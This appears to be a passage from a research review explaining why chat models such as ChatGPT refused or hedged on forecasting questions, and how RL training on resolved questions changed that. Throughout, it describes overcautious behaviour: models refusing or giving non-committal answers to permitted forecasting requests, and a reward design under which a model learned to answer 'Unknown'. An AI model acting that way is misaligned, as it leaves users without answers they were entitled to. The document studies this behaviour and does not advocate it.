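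Base models are the hardest to test in these comparisons. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found them unstable when asked questions directly, so the study put three worked examples in the prompt. Because examples also teach a model how to format its answer, the study ran one version with lists and emphasis in the examples and one without. In a forecasting test, an example that ends in "15%" would teach the model to give a number, and one that ends in "it is too early to say" would teach it not to. The examples should therefore be about something other than forecasting, and every checkpoint should receive them. The chat versions should also get the question without examples, in their normal format, since that is how users encountered the reluctance.

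Each form of reluctance needs its own measure:

- **Refusals:** their share of all replies. With about 200 questions per checkpoint, a rise from 10% to 20% would be detectable roughly four times in five.
- **Non-committal answers:** their share of all replies, as judged by people who don't know which checkpoint wrote the reply.
- **Hedged numbers:** whether moving the stated probabilities away from 50% improves the Brier score. The model's implicit forecasts would show whether it had a better estimate that it didn't state.

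Even if refusals rose suddenly after one stage, that stage might not be the whole cause. DPO, for example, might amplify a phrase that the model had learned from a few supervised examples. To check this, researchers could remove every supervised example that declines to predict something, repeat the supervised fine-tuning, and run the same DPO again. If the refusals no longer appeared, the examples had been necessary.

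Even then, the result might not apply to ChatGPT in 2022. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2 built its preference data from answers by OLMo and 20 other models. GPT-4o, rather than human raters, scored the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. If OLMo were reluctant to forecast, the reluctance could have come from chat models that already had it.

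## What developers' instructions, data and policies say

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper lists over-hedging among the simple mistakes that the company's largest InstructGPT model still made. When someone asked it a simple question, it sometimes replied that there was no one answer and gave several, even when one answer was fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened partly because they had instructed labelers to "reward epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit the limits of what one knows. Labelers may therefore have rewarded answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to do the same.

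Ouyang and colleagues give an example close to a forecasting question, which asks what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result because too many unpredictable factors were involved. One factor it listed was the distance between the cannonball and the pumpkin at the moment of impact, but that distance is always zero. It didn't mention until its last sentence that the pumpkin might fall to the ground, crack or disintegrate. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode.

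This question doesn't involve recent news, money or elections, so neither a knowledge cutoff nor a rule about sensitive subjects can explain the reply. The base version of GPT-3 gave a definite but ridiculous answer, that the cannonball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets. The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't show how common such replies were.

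### From an instruction to a habit

Suppose a labeler compares two replies to the question of whether a bill will pass. One gives a 10% chance, and the other says nobody can know. A labeler who remembers the instruction about humility may prefer the second, although the first is humble too. The reward model is trained on the labeler's choice without the instruction, so after enough comparisons like this one, it may give a higher score to any reply that calls the future unpredictable.

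The labelers' preference would not have to be strong. In the earlier example of preference training amplifying a mild preference, refusals rose from 5% to 89% of replies when the two scores differed by five times $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, so a difference of 0.1 would be enough for the same rise. At that difference, labelers would choose the non-committal reply 52.5% of the time. The actual effect was probably smaller, partly because OpenAI also mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

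Labelers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, but their disagreement would not have stopped the model from learning a bias in the instructions they were given. Differences in personal taste tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, while an instruction shifts all the labelers' choices in the same direction.

The lengths of the example answers are weak evidence of when in training the habit arose. Labelers wrote about nine in ten of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and three quarters of the example answers to those prompts were no longer than 41 tokens. The pumpkin reply is nearly 100 words long. InstructGPT is therefore more likely to have learned long hedges in preference training than by copying typical examples, though a few long examples might have been enough to teach them.

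The excerpt OpenAI printed from its labeling instructions doesn't mention humility. It comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, when labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, whereas they had put helpfulness first when producing training data. One passage warns against misplaced doubt. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should point out that she didn't, rather than say "It's not totally clear". The excerpt also tells labelers to mark down rambling answers. A labeler who followed it closely would have had good reason to reject the pumpkin reply.

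Safety tuning is an unlikely cause of the reply that there was "no way to accurately predict" something, because the reply appeared in an OpenAI model before the company had trained its models to refuse harmful requests. InstructGPT followed instructions in most cases even when the result could do harm. Ouyang and colleagues were still considering refusal training as a future step, and they warned that it might make a model refuse innocuous requests too. Halawi and colleagues later attributed refusals and hedged forecasts to safety training without considering that such replies could arise without it.

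Another of the paper's results fits this explanation. The researchers gave the models questions that invite common misconceptions and told them to reply "I have no comment" when they weren't certain. The models trained with reinforcement learning tended to decline to answer rather than confidently state a falsehood, and base GPT-3 was not as good at this. RLHF had made the models more willing to decline when the prompt allowed it. That is usually desirable, but the answer to a forecasting question is always uncertain, so a model that declines whenever it isn't certain will never give a forecast.

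The humility instruction is the best-documented explanation for over-hedging, but the researchers wrote only that they "suspect" it was "partly" responsible. They report no experiment in which labelers worked without the instruction. They also don't show the supervised model's reply to the pumpkin question, which would have helped to separate the effect of imitation from the effect of reward. Evidence about InstructGPT also doesn't establish what OpenAI told the people who rated ChatGPT's answers.

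### Financial advice and opinions

DeepMind took a more explicit approach with Sparrow, a research chatbot that could look things up on Google. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave it 23 rules, at least two of which could discourage forecasts:

- "Do not offer financial advice", with the exception that general questions about investment are fine.
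- Do not claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs.

The researchers showed each rater one rule and asked them to try to make the chatbot, Sparrow, break it in conversation. The rater then judged whether it had. The team used these judgements to train a rule reward model, which estimates the probability that a reply breaks a given rule. Reinforcement learning combined this estimate with a separate score for how much raters preferred the reply. After training, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

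A rule reward model could easily extend the ban on financial advice to forecasts. Raters trying to provoke a violation will ask which shares to buy, and many replies that break the rule will contain statements about future prices. The reward model may then treat such statements as a sign of a violation, even when the user only wants to know where inflation is heading. The rule about opinions could spread similarly, because people often introduce forecasts with "I think". Glaese and colleagues did not test for either effect. The 8% figure counts only broken rules, so it does not measure how often Sparrow declined to answer harmless questions. Sparrow's helpfulness rules also included answering the user's question, which worked against such refusals.

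Sparrow was not a commercial product, and its developers wrote that the rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use. Still, a leading laboratory was training a model on a financial-advice rule in September 2022. The developers had consulted an in-house legal expert about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice, so Digital Trends' guess that fear of liability explained ChatGPT's refusals was at least reasonable for the industry.

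Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. According to von Recum and colleagues, Askell's group also wanted it to notice when it might be giving "very sensitive or consequential advice" and to respond with modesty and care. That could cover a question about an election or someone's savings, but probably not one about snow. An assistant could also meet this requirement by giving a probability and explaining its weaknesses. In Anthropic's next paper, human raters chose the more helpful or less harmful reply without a detailed list of what counted as either. A rater who thought a confident prediction was irresponsible could therefore choose the other reply without any written rule against predictions.

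### A policy for customers

Pham and Cunningham suspected that OpenAI's usage policies caused ChatGPT's refusals. Those policies are conditions that customers must meet to use OpenAI's services. A developer who sells betting tips written by a model can break them even if the model answered every question as its trainers intended. OpenAI can then close the developer's account without changing the model.

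Such a policy affects a model's replies only if the company builds it into a system prompt or into training, as DeepMind did with its rules for Sparrow. Von Recum and colleagues summarise a later method from OpenAI, in which Mu and colleagues (2024) trained models to check whether a reply has certain features, such as threatening language. Mu's team combined these checks into rules and used the result directly as a reward. OpenAI published only a simplified content policy with four categories, so outsiders can't check whether the policy it uses for its products mentions predictions.

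The usage policies don't prohibit prediction itself, so training ChatGPT to follow them faithfully would not have taught it to refuse Pham and Cunningham's questions. The policies could have caused those refusals only if ChatGPT had learned in training to apply them well beyond their wording. This is plausible, but it would be a side effect of training rather than the deliberate limit on prediction that Pham and Cunningham suggested.

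### Datasets that treat the future as unknowable

Researchers outside the large companies built several collections of questions that a model should recognise as having no answer, and these collections often included questions about the future. Amayuelas and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write unanswerable questions and explain why nobody could answer them. Their 3,437 questions fall into six categories.

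| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 676 | How do you describe happiness? |
| Future | 659 | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? |
| Ambiguous | 577 | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? |
| Counterfactual | 568 | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? |
| False assumption | 520 | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? |
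| Unsolved problem | 437 | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? |

To score a model, the researchers compared its replies with a list of phrases such as "It is difficult to predict" and "It is impossible to know". A reply to an unanswerable question counted as correct if it contained or closely resembled one of these phrases. A reply that named five companies and gave each a sensible probability of being the top stock would therefore probably fail, while one that only said the future is hard to predict would pass.

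Other datasets draw the same line:

- *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* has 1,032 unanswerable questions, some of them about imagined futures, and 2,337 answerable ones. Three analysts judged each candidate separately, and the researchers kept an unanswerable question only if all three agreed.
- *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) has a category called "Futuristic Questions", with the top-performing stock of 2030 as its example. One of its prompts asks a model whether a question is known or unknown and allows no other answer.
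- *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, groups datasets of this kind under knowledge that is unknown regardless of the model, and refers to the "unpredictable nature of future inquiries".

The example about stocks fits its label, because any single company is very unlikely to be the best performer in ten years. It is a poor model for questions about the future in general, because a model that must choose between "known" and "unknown" cannot give a probability.

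Von Recum and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they sorted refusals by reason. Their definition of "unknown information" includes whether a future event will occur, but their two examples are the size of John F. Kennedy's left index toe and the colour of Alexander the Great's eyes. They put a question about the weather in 2050, which the model refuses because the date is too distant, under "knowledge cutoff", although newer training text would not help answer it. Another category, "missing identity", covers refusals to state preferences, such as which sports team the model supports. A model that had learned to refuse such questions might also refuse to predict which team will win.

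They labelled 8,650 refusals by category, taking them from public datasets. More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chat models. When four people independently labelled 501 of the refusals, all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases, partly because models often refuse in one short sentence without giving a reason. The labelled set leaves out replies that avoid the question without openly declining, so it can't be used to estimate how common non-committal answers were.

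### How few examples are enough

Amayuelas and colleagues also compared base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 before any fine-tuning on the study's questions. The table gives F1 scores for how well each model's uncertainty phrases separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the score. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.5 here.

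| Llama 2 size | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.561 | 0.742 |
| 13 billion | 0.512 | 0.545 |
| 70 billion | 0.513 | 0.721 |

The base models did little better than guessing, while two of the three chat models did much better. The researchers thought Meta's RLHF data might have contained something similar to their questions. This is one of the few comparisons in which chat training made a model more likely to decline when it should, and it fits poorly with the idea that reluctance arose entirely in pretraining. But fewer than one in five of the unanswerable questions were about the future, and the scores don't separate them from the rest. A base model may also do badly because it continues the text instead of answering. It is also unclear why the 13-billion-parameter model changed so little.

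GPT-3.5 scored 0.747 and GPT-4 scored 0.762 without fine-tuning on these questions, so OpenAI's models had already learned to express doubt about most of them. They could have learned this from examples of unanswerable questions or from raters who liked humility, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Fine-tuning experiments with the dataset show that a model can acquire the habit from a few hundred examples. The team trained Llama 2 models on between 32 and 1,024 questions. The base models improved noticeably after about 256 questions and the chat models after about 512. In InstructGPT's supervised training set, 256 examples would have made up 2% of the total, though they might have less effect when mixed with thousands of others.

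The habit also spread to questions that have answers. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, the 7-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 30% to 21%, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 33% to 22%. The researchers suggested that the models had begun to express too much uncertainty. In a separate test, several copies of the smaller model debated multiple-choice questions. The share of replies close to a stock phrase of doubt rose from 7% to 11% on a broad exam and from 6% to 14% on common-sense questions. One of those questions asked for the process of going somewhere. A fine-tuned copy first said the question "may be unknown" because it was vague, but then chose "transporting" from the options.

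No early commercial chat model is known to have been trained on any of these datasets. Companies keep most of their training data private, as von Recum and colleagues point out, so ChatGPT's data could have included similar examples. The experiments with Llama 2 show only that a company could have produced the reluctance with a few hundred well-meant examples.

### Raters who dislike "I'm not sure"

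OpenAI's explanation appears to conflict with later research on preferences. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, human raters and a reward model both tended to mark down answers that expressed doubt. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and claims that current reward models don't encourage humility because raters don't consistently reward it, but it offers little direct evidence. It cites a comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to physicians' without separately checking the facts. This suggests that style matters to raters, but it doesn't show which style they prefer when an answer is uncertain.

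Both findings could be right, because a refusal to predict can be worded confidently. "I'm not sure, but I think the bill will fail" expresses doubt about an answer, while "It is impossible to predict whether the bill will pass" is a firm statement about the question. Most of the phrases that Amayuelas and colleagues used to detect uncertainty are also statements about the question. Of the sixteen they applied to all their datasets, only "We do not know" and "I'm not sure" describe the speaker's own state of mind. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident wording could therefore give a high score to a confident refusal.

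Raters also cannot check a forecast when they judge it, so a number may seem invented to them, while nobody can prove a refusal wrong. OpenAI's labelers recorded whether each answer contained made-up information, and a labeler might well have counted an unexplained "12%" as made up.

Raters' instructions matter too. People may prefer confident answers by default but reward caution when an employer asks for humility. To measure how much each explanation contributes, researchers could have a reward model score four replies to the same forecasting question: a plain prediction, a prediction with "I'm not sure", a bare probability and a firm statement that nobody can know. If the firm statement scored highest and the prediction with "I'm not sure" scored lowest, the two findings would be compatible. If both scored low, that would be evidence that the refusals did not come from raters' preferences.

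### Published principles

Anthropic took a different approach to feedback in 2022, when Bai and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of principles, and had an AI model judge whether replies followed it. This removed some of the dependence on individual raters' tastes but still required judgement. Von Recum and colleagues note that the prompts used vague words such as "toxic", "dangerous" and "harmful" and left the model to decide what they covered. A forecast of snow in Oslo fits none of these words, but a cautious model might judge a prediction that a bank will fail to be dangerous, so this method could also have produced reluctance about some forecasts and not others.

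OpenAI published the Model Spec, which included six rules, in 2024. Three of them were to comply with the law, protect privacy and not provide information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm. None of these three would normally rule out a forecast. The document came too late to explain why ChatGPT refused forecasts in early 2023. Von Recum and colleagues also found it unclear how OpenAI applied the rules when it selected training data.

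By 2026, some researchers were worried that models expressed too little uncertainty. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often remain uncertain after post-training has pushed them towards confident answers, and that a prompt alone can bring the hedging back. The study changed one sentence in the system prompt of AI agents that came across conflicting information during a task. The agents acknowledged uncertainty more often, but their accuracy did not consistently improve. This suggests that a sentence in ChatGPT's system prompt could have made it more cautious in 2023, even if its training had not.

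## What happened when models were trained to forecast

Another way to study the reluctance is to train a model to forecast and see how much training it needs. A few thousand questions can teach a model to put numbers on its expectations, but they can't teach it much about elections, courts or consumer prices. If a reluctant model became a good forecaster after so little training, it must have had most of the ability already.

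Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 to imitate good forecasts. Several later studies instead used reinforcement learning on resolved questions, whose outcomes the researchers knew but the model did not. The model receives a question, usually with news from before a chosen date, then reasons and states a probability. A program computes a reward from that probability and the outcome, typically the negative Brier score, so the reward does not depend on a rater's judgment of how reasonable the answer sounds. Training then makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

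### Why hedging and refusing lose points

Suppose the evidence available to a model supports a probability of $q$, and the model states $p$. The event happens with probability $q$, which costs $(1-p)^2$, and otherwise the cost is $p^2$. The expected Brier score is therefore

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The right-hand side is the earlier formula for the average score, and only its second term, the penalty for hedging, depends on $p$. That penalty is zero only when $p=q$, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property "strictly proper".

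The scoring formula gives no value for a refusal, so researchers have to choose one. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* gave a missing probability a reward of −1, the same as for a forecast of 100% on an event that doesn't happen. A model can always answer 50% and lose only 0.25, so it never does better by refusing. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on live questions as their outcomes arrive, uses the same penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that a penalty for badly formed answers does not change which forecast is best.

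The choice of penalty matters a great deal. If a refusal cost nothing, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question.

### Training on Polymarket questions

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because a second pass would have let it memorise outcomes. In further runs, they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

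They tested the models on 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14B model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training with ReMax, seven samples combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training with Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Trained by reinforcement learning with either ReMax or a modified version of GRPO, a fairly small model roughly matched or beat the much larger o1, but did much worse than the market. In a simulation of one-share bets on every question, the ReMax model made $52 on bets that cost $433, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions with market prices between 40% and 60%, the most uncertain range.

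Most of the improvement probably came from better numbers rather than from the model becoming less reluctant to give them. The model already scored better than 0.25 before the training, so it was giving informative forecasts. The paper mentions that answers "occasionally" lacked a valid probability, sometimes because the model failed to answer, but does not give a rate. The test scored a missing forecast as 0.25. If the untrained model had scored 0.190 whenever it answered, about 42% of its forecasts would have had to be missing to bring its score to 0.215, which is far more than "occasionally" suggests.

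### How the reward changes boldness

Standard GRPO made the model's forecasts much more extreme, with 39.3% in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale and many at exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model described it as improbable that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, and gave a probability of 0.000. After training with Modified GRPO, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those two tenths.

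Both versions of GRPO used the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step the modified version skips.

A simplified case with two answers shows why this matters. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model answers 90% once and 100% once. If the event happens, the bolder answer wins by 0.01. If it doesn't, the bolder answer loses by 0.19. On average the 90% answer does better, as it should:

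$$0.9\times 0.01-0.1\times 0.19=-0.01$$

Dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, however large the gap was. Each rare, large loss that should have made the model more cautious therefore counts no more than each frequent, small gain. Since the bolder answer wins nine times in ten, training pushes the model towards 100%.

When training used about 100,000 questions and a set of guardrails, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, up from 7.9%. The guardrails penalised gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations, which had appeared in earlier runs. The amount of data also changed, so the rise can't be attributed to the guardrails alone. Neither a higher nor a lower share is better in itself, because some Polymarket questions are close to certain.

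These differences arose without anyone asking for bold or cautious forecasts, so a cluster of forecasts near 50% is poor evidence that somebody wanted a cautious model.

### Five scores with the same honest answer

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the reward more directly. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on up to 7,076 questions drawn from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. They repeated the training with five different scores, using the same data and settings each time. All five scores are strictly proper, so an ideal forecaster would give the same probabilities under each.

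The scores differ in how severely they penalize errors at different probabilities. The Brier score penalizes saying 1% when the evidence supports 10% as much as saying 41% when it supports 50%. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, penalizes the first error almost nine times as much as the second. Another score, Beta(8,8), concentrates its penalties around 50%.

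| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Missing forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.00% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.00% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.02% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.00% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.27% |

On these 965 test questions, a forecaster who always gave the average frequency of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The model scored only a little better than that before training and clearly better afterwards, though the Beta(8,8) reward barely improved its calibration. The main comparison included only one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic versions three times each, the logarithmic version again had the lower average calibration error but was only very slightly more accurate.

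The trained models gave many more low probabilities. In a statistical breakdown, more than half of the Brier-trained model's improvement came from removing a systematic bias, and a smaller part came from making better use of information. This fits the idea that a model can know much of what is relevant and still state numbers that are too high or too low. But the model may also have learned something simpler, that only 27% of the events in the training questions happened.

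GPT-OSS-120B was not reluctant to give forecasts before training. Its missing rate was 0.02%, or one forecast in 4,825. Like the Polymarket study, this one shows that training can improve the forecasts of a model that already gives them, but it does not show how quickly training would work on a model that refuses.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that when models are trained to forecast past events, the resolved questions may already appear in their pretraining data, in which case some apparent forecasting is memory. It also calls for comparing this training with a simple correction applied to the numbers from a model that hasn't had it. If the correction worked as well, much of the improvement from training would be rescaling.

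### A reward that produced "Unknown"

Training for forecasting can even lead models to give non-committal answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on about 52,000 questions without fixed answer options, about events up to April 2025. A similar question about a later event asked who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. When trained with one reward, it answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, in about 40% of samples.

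That reward was an adapted Brier score. A correct answer with stated probability $q$ earned $1-(1-q)^2$, and a wrong one cost $q^2$. If the model's best guess has a chance $c$ of being right and it states that chance honestly, its expected reward is

$$c\big[1-(1-c)^2\big]-(1-c)c^2=c^2$$

A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, whereas "Unknown" with a probability of zero earns 0. The guess still scores higher, but the difference is so small that training hardly encouraged guessing.

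Chandak and colleagues then added one point to the reward for a correct answer. The expected reward for the same guess rose to 0.11, and the share of samples answering "Unknown" fell to about 4%. Because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, exaggerating confidence earned the model no extra reward. Accuracy improved, and calibration did not get noticeably worse.

OpenAI's published account of InstructGPT's training includes no reward of this kind, so such a reward is an unlikely source of ChatGPT's refusals. But here a model learned to avoid committing itself simply because good guesses received almost no reward, without raters who liked caution or a rule about sensitive subjects.

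The improved calibration carried over to factual questions, and Chandak and colleagues also suggest using it to replace any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". This is sensible for facts, but in a forecast with twenty plausible candidates, even the best available estimate could fall below 10% and be suppressed.

### How current models respond

Recent tests of general-purpose models report few or no refusals. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) put 150 questions about events in 2025, including 25 on finance, to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had to answer yes or no and state its confidence. The paper mentions no refusals, even on finance, where ChatGPT had been very unwilling to make forecasts in 2023.

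Their results are less useful for measuring hedging. They report that GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes-or-no answers, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in "no" when it was scored on the probability of "yes".

Agents that search for information over several steps still sometimes fail to give a forecast. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested such agents on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In an early version, the model Kimi K2.5 submitted a forecast for only 6.2% of the market questions. When the agent kept a running estimate as it worked, the rate rose to 82.4%. Murphy treats the missing forecasts as failed submissions rather than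 refusals. For the agent without a running estimate, the software entered 0.5 whenever a run failed, so anyone who saw only the final numbers could have mistaken a technical failure for hedging.

Murphy's software also kept every submitted probability between 2% and 98%, so a forecast of 2% may originally have been lower. A fitted correction that could stretch or compress the probabilities did not clearly improve the overall forecasts of the main agent, which was built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is evidence against a large, uniform pull towards 50%, but the agent also saw market prices, which would have reduced any such pull.

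Metaculus runs a benchmark called FutureEval, which tests major models with a standard prompt and holds tournaments for bots built by outside developers. According to its launch announcement (Metaculus, 2026), FutureEval scores accuracy, calibration and discrimination (how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't). The announcement does not list refusal rate as a measure. At the time, Metaculus projected that AI systems could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

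The gap between bots and professional forecasters narrowed quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season on a scale where 0 is a tie. The team of the ten best bots scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 (announced in Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*) and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = .935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The bots also varied widely in quality, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

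In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a writer who works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. It gives more weight to the Forecasting Research Institute's July finding that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench.

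Most leading systems are general-purpose models inside specialised software. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ChatGPT and Claude on their own are about six months behind these systems. Scott Alexander, who had expected "boring boilerplate" from GPT-4 in 2023, tried FutureSearch's system for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). He asked how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After about five minutes it answered 7%, with reasons. Nobody can check that forecast for years, but the system gave a definite answer to a question that would probably have been labelled unknowable in the datasets of 2023.

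All these systems are instructed to produce a probability. They are good evidence that current models can forecast and will do so when told to, but much weaker evidence of how they answer casual questions in a chat window, where the reluctance was most obvious.

### Why removing a habit does not reveal its source

Training on problems with checkable answers might have helped to reduce refusals, because a model that gives no answer earns no reward. But in May 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, ChatGPT-3.5 already named a winner in every direct trial for Best Actor. And o1-mini, which was trained this way, later left almost 12% of forecasting requests unanswered. Developers could also have reduced refusals by changing the supervised examples, the raters' guidelines or the system prompt.

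Training a model to forecast also doesn't show where its reluctance came from. Suppose one model refuses to give a probability because it copied a phrase from its supervised examples, and another refuses because raters rewarded caution. If both lose a full point for every refusal, both will learn to give numbers, and their behaviour afterwards won't show which cause each model had.

Such training may not work on a model that always refuses. If all eight attempts at a question are refusals, they earn the same reward, and a method that compares them has nothing to reinforce. If each attempt has a 5% chance of including a number, about a third of the groups of eight will contain at least one, which training can build on. ChatGPT gave no economic figures in any of Pham and Cunningham's direct trials, so researchers would probably have needed a firmer prompt or some example forecasts first.

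To test how far the change spreads, researchers could take a model that refuses forecasts on many subjects, train it to forecast using only sports questions, and then ask it about inflation and share prices. If it began to answer those too, the refusals probably came from one general habit. If it answered only sports questions, separate rules for sensitive subjects would be more likely, although the model might just have learned that sports questions should be answered with numbers.
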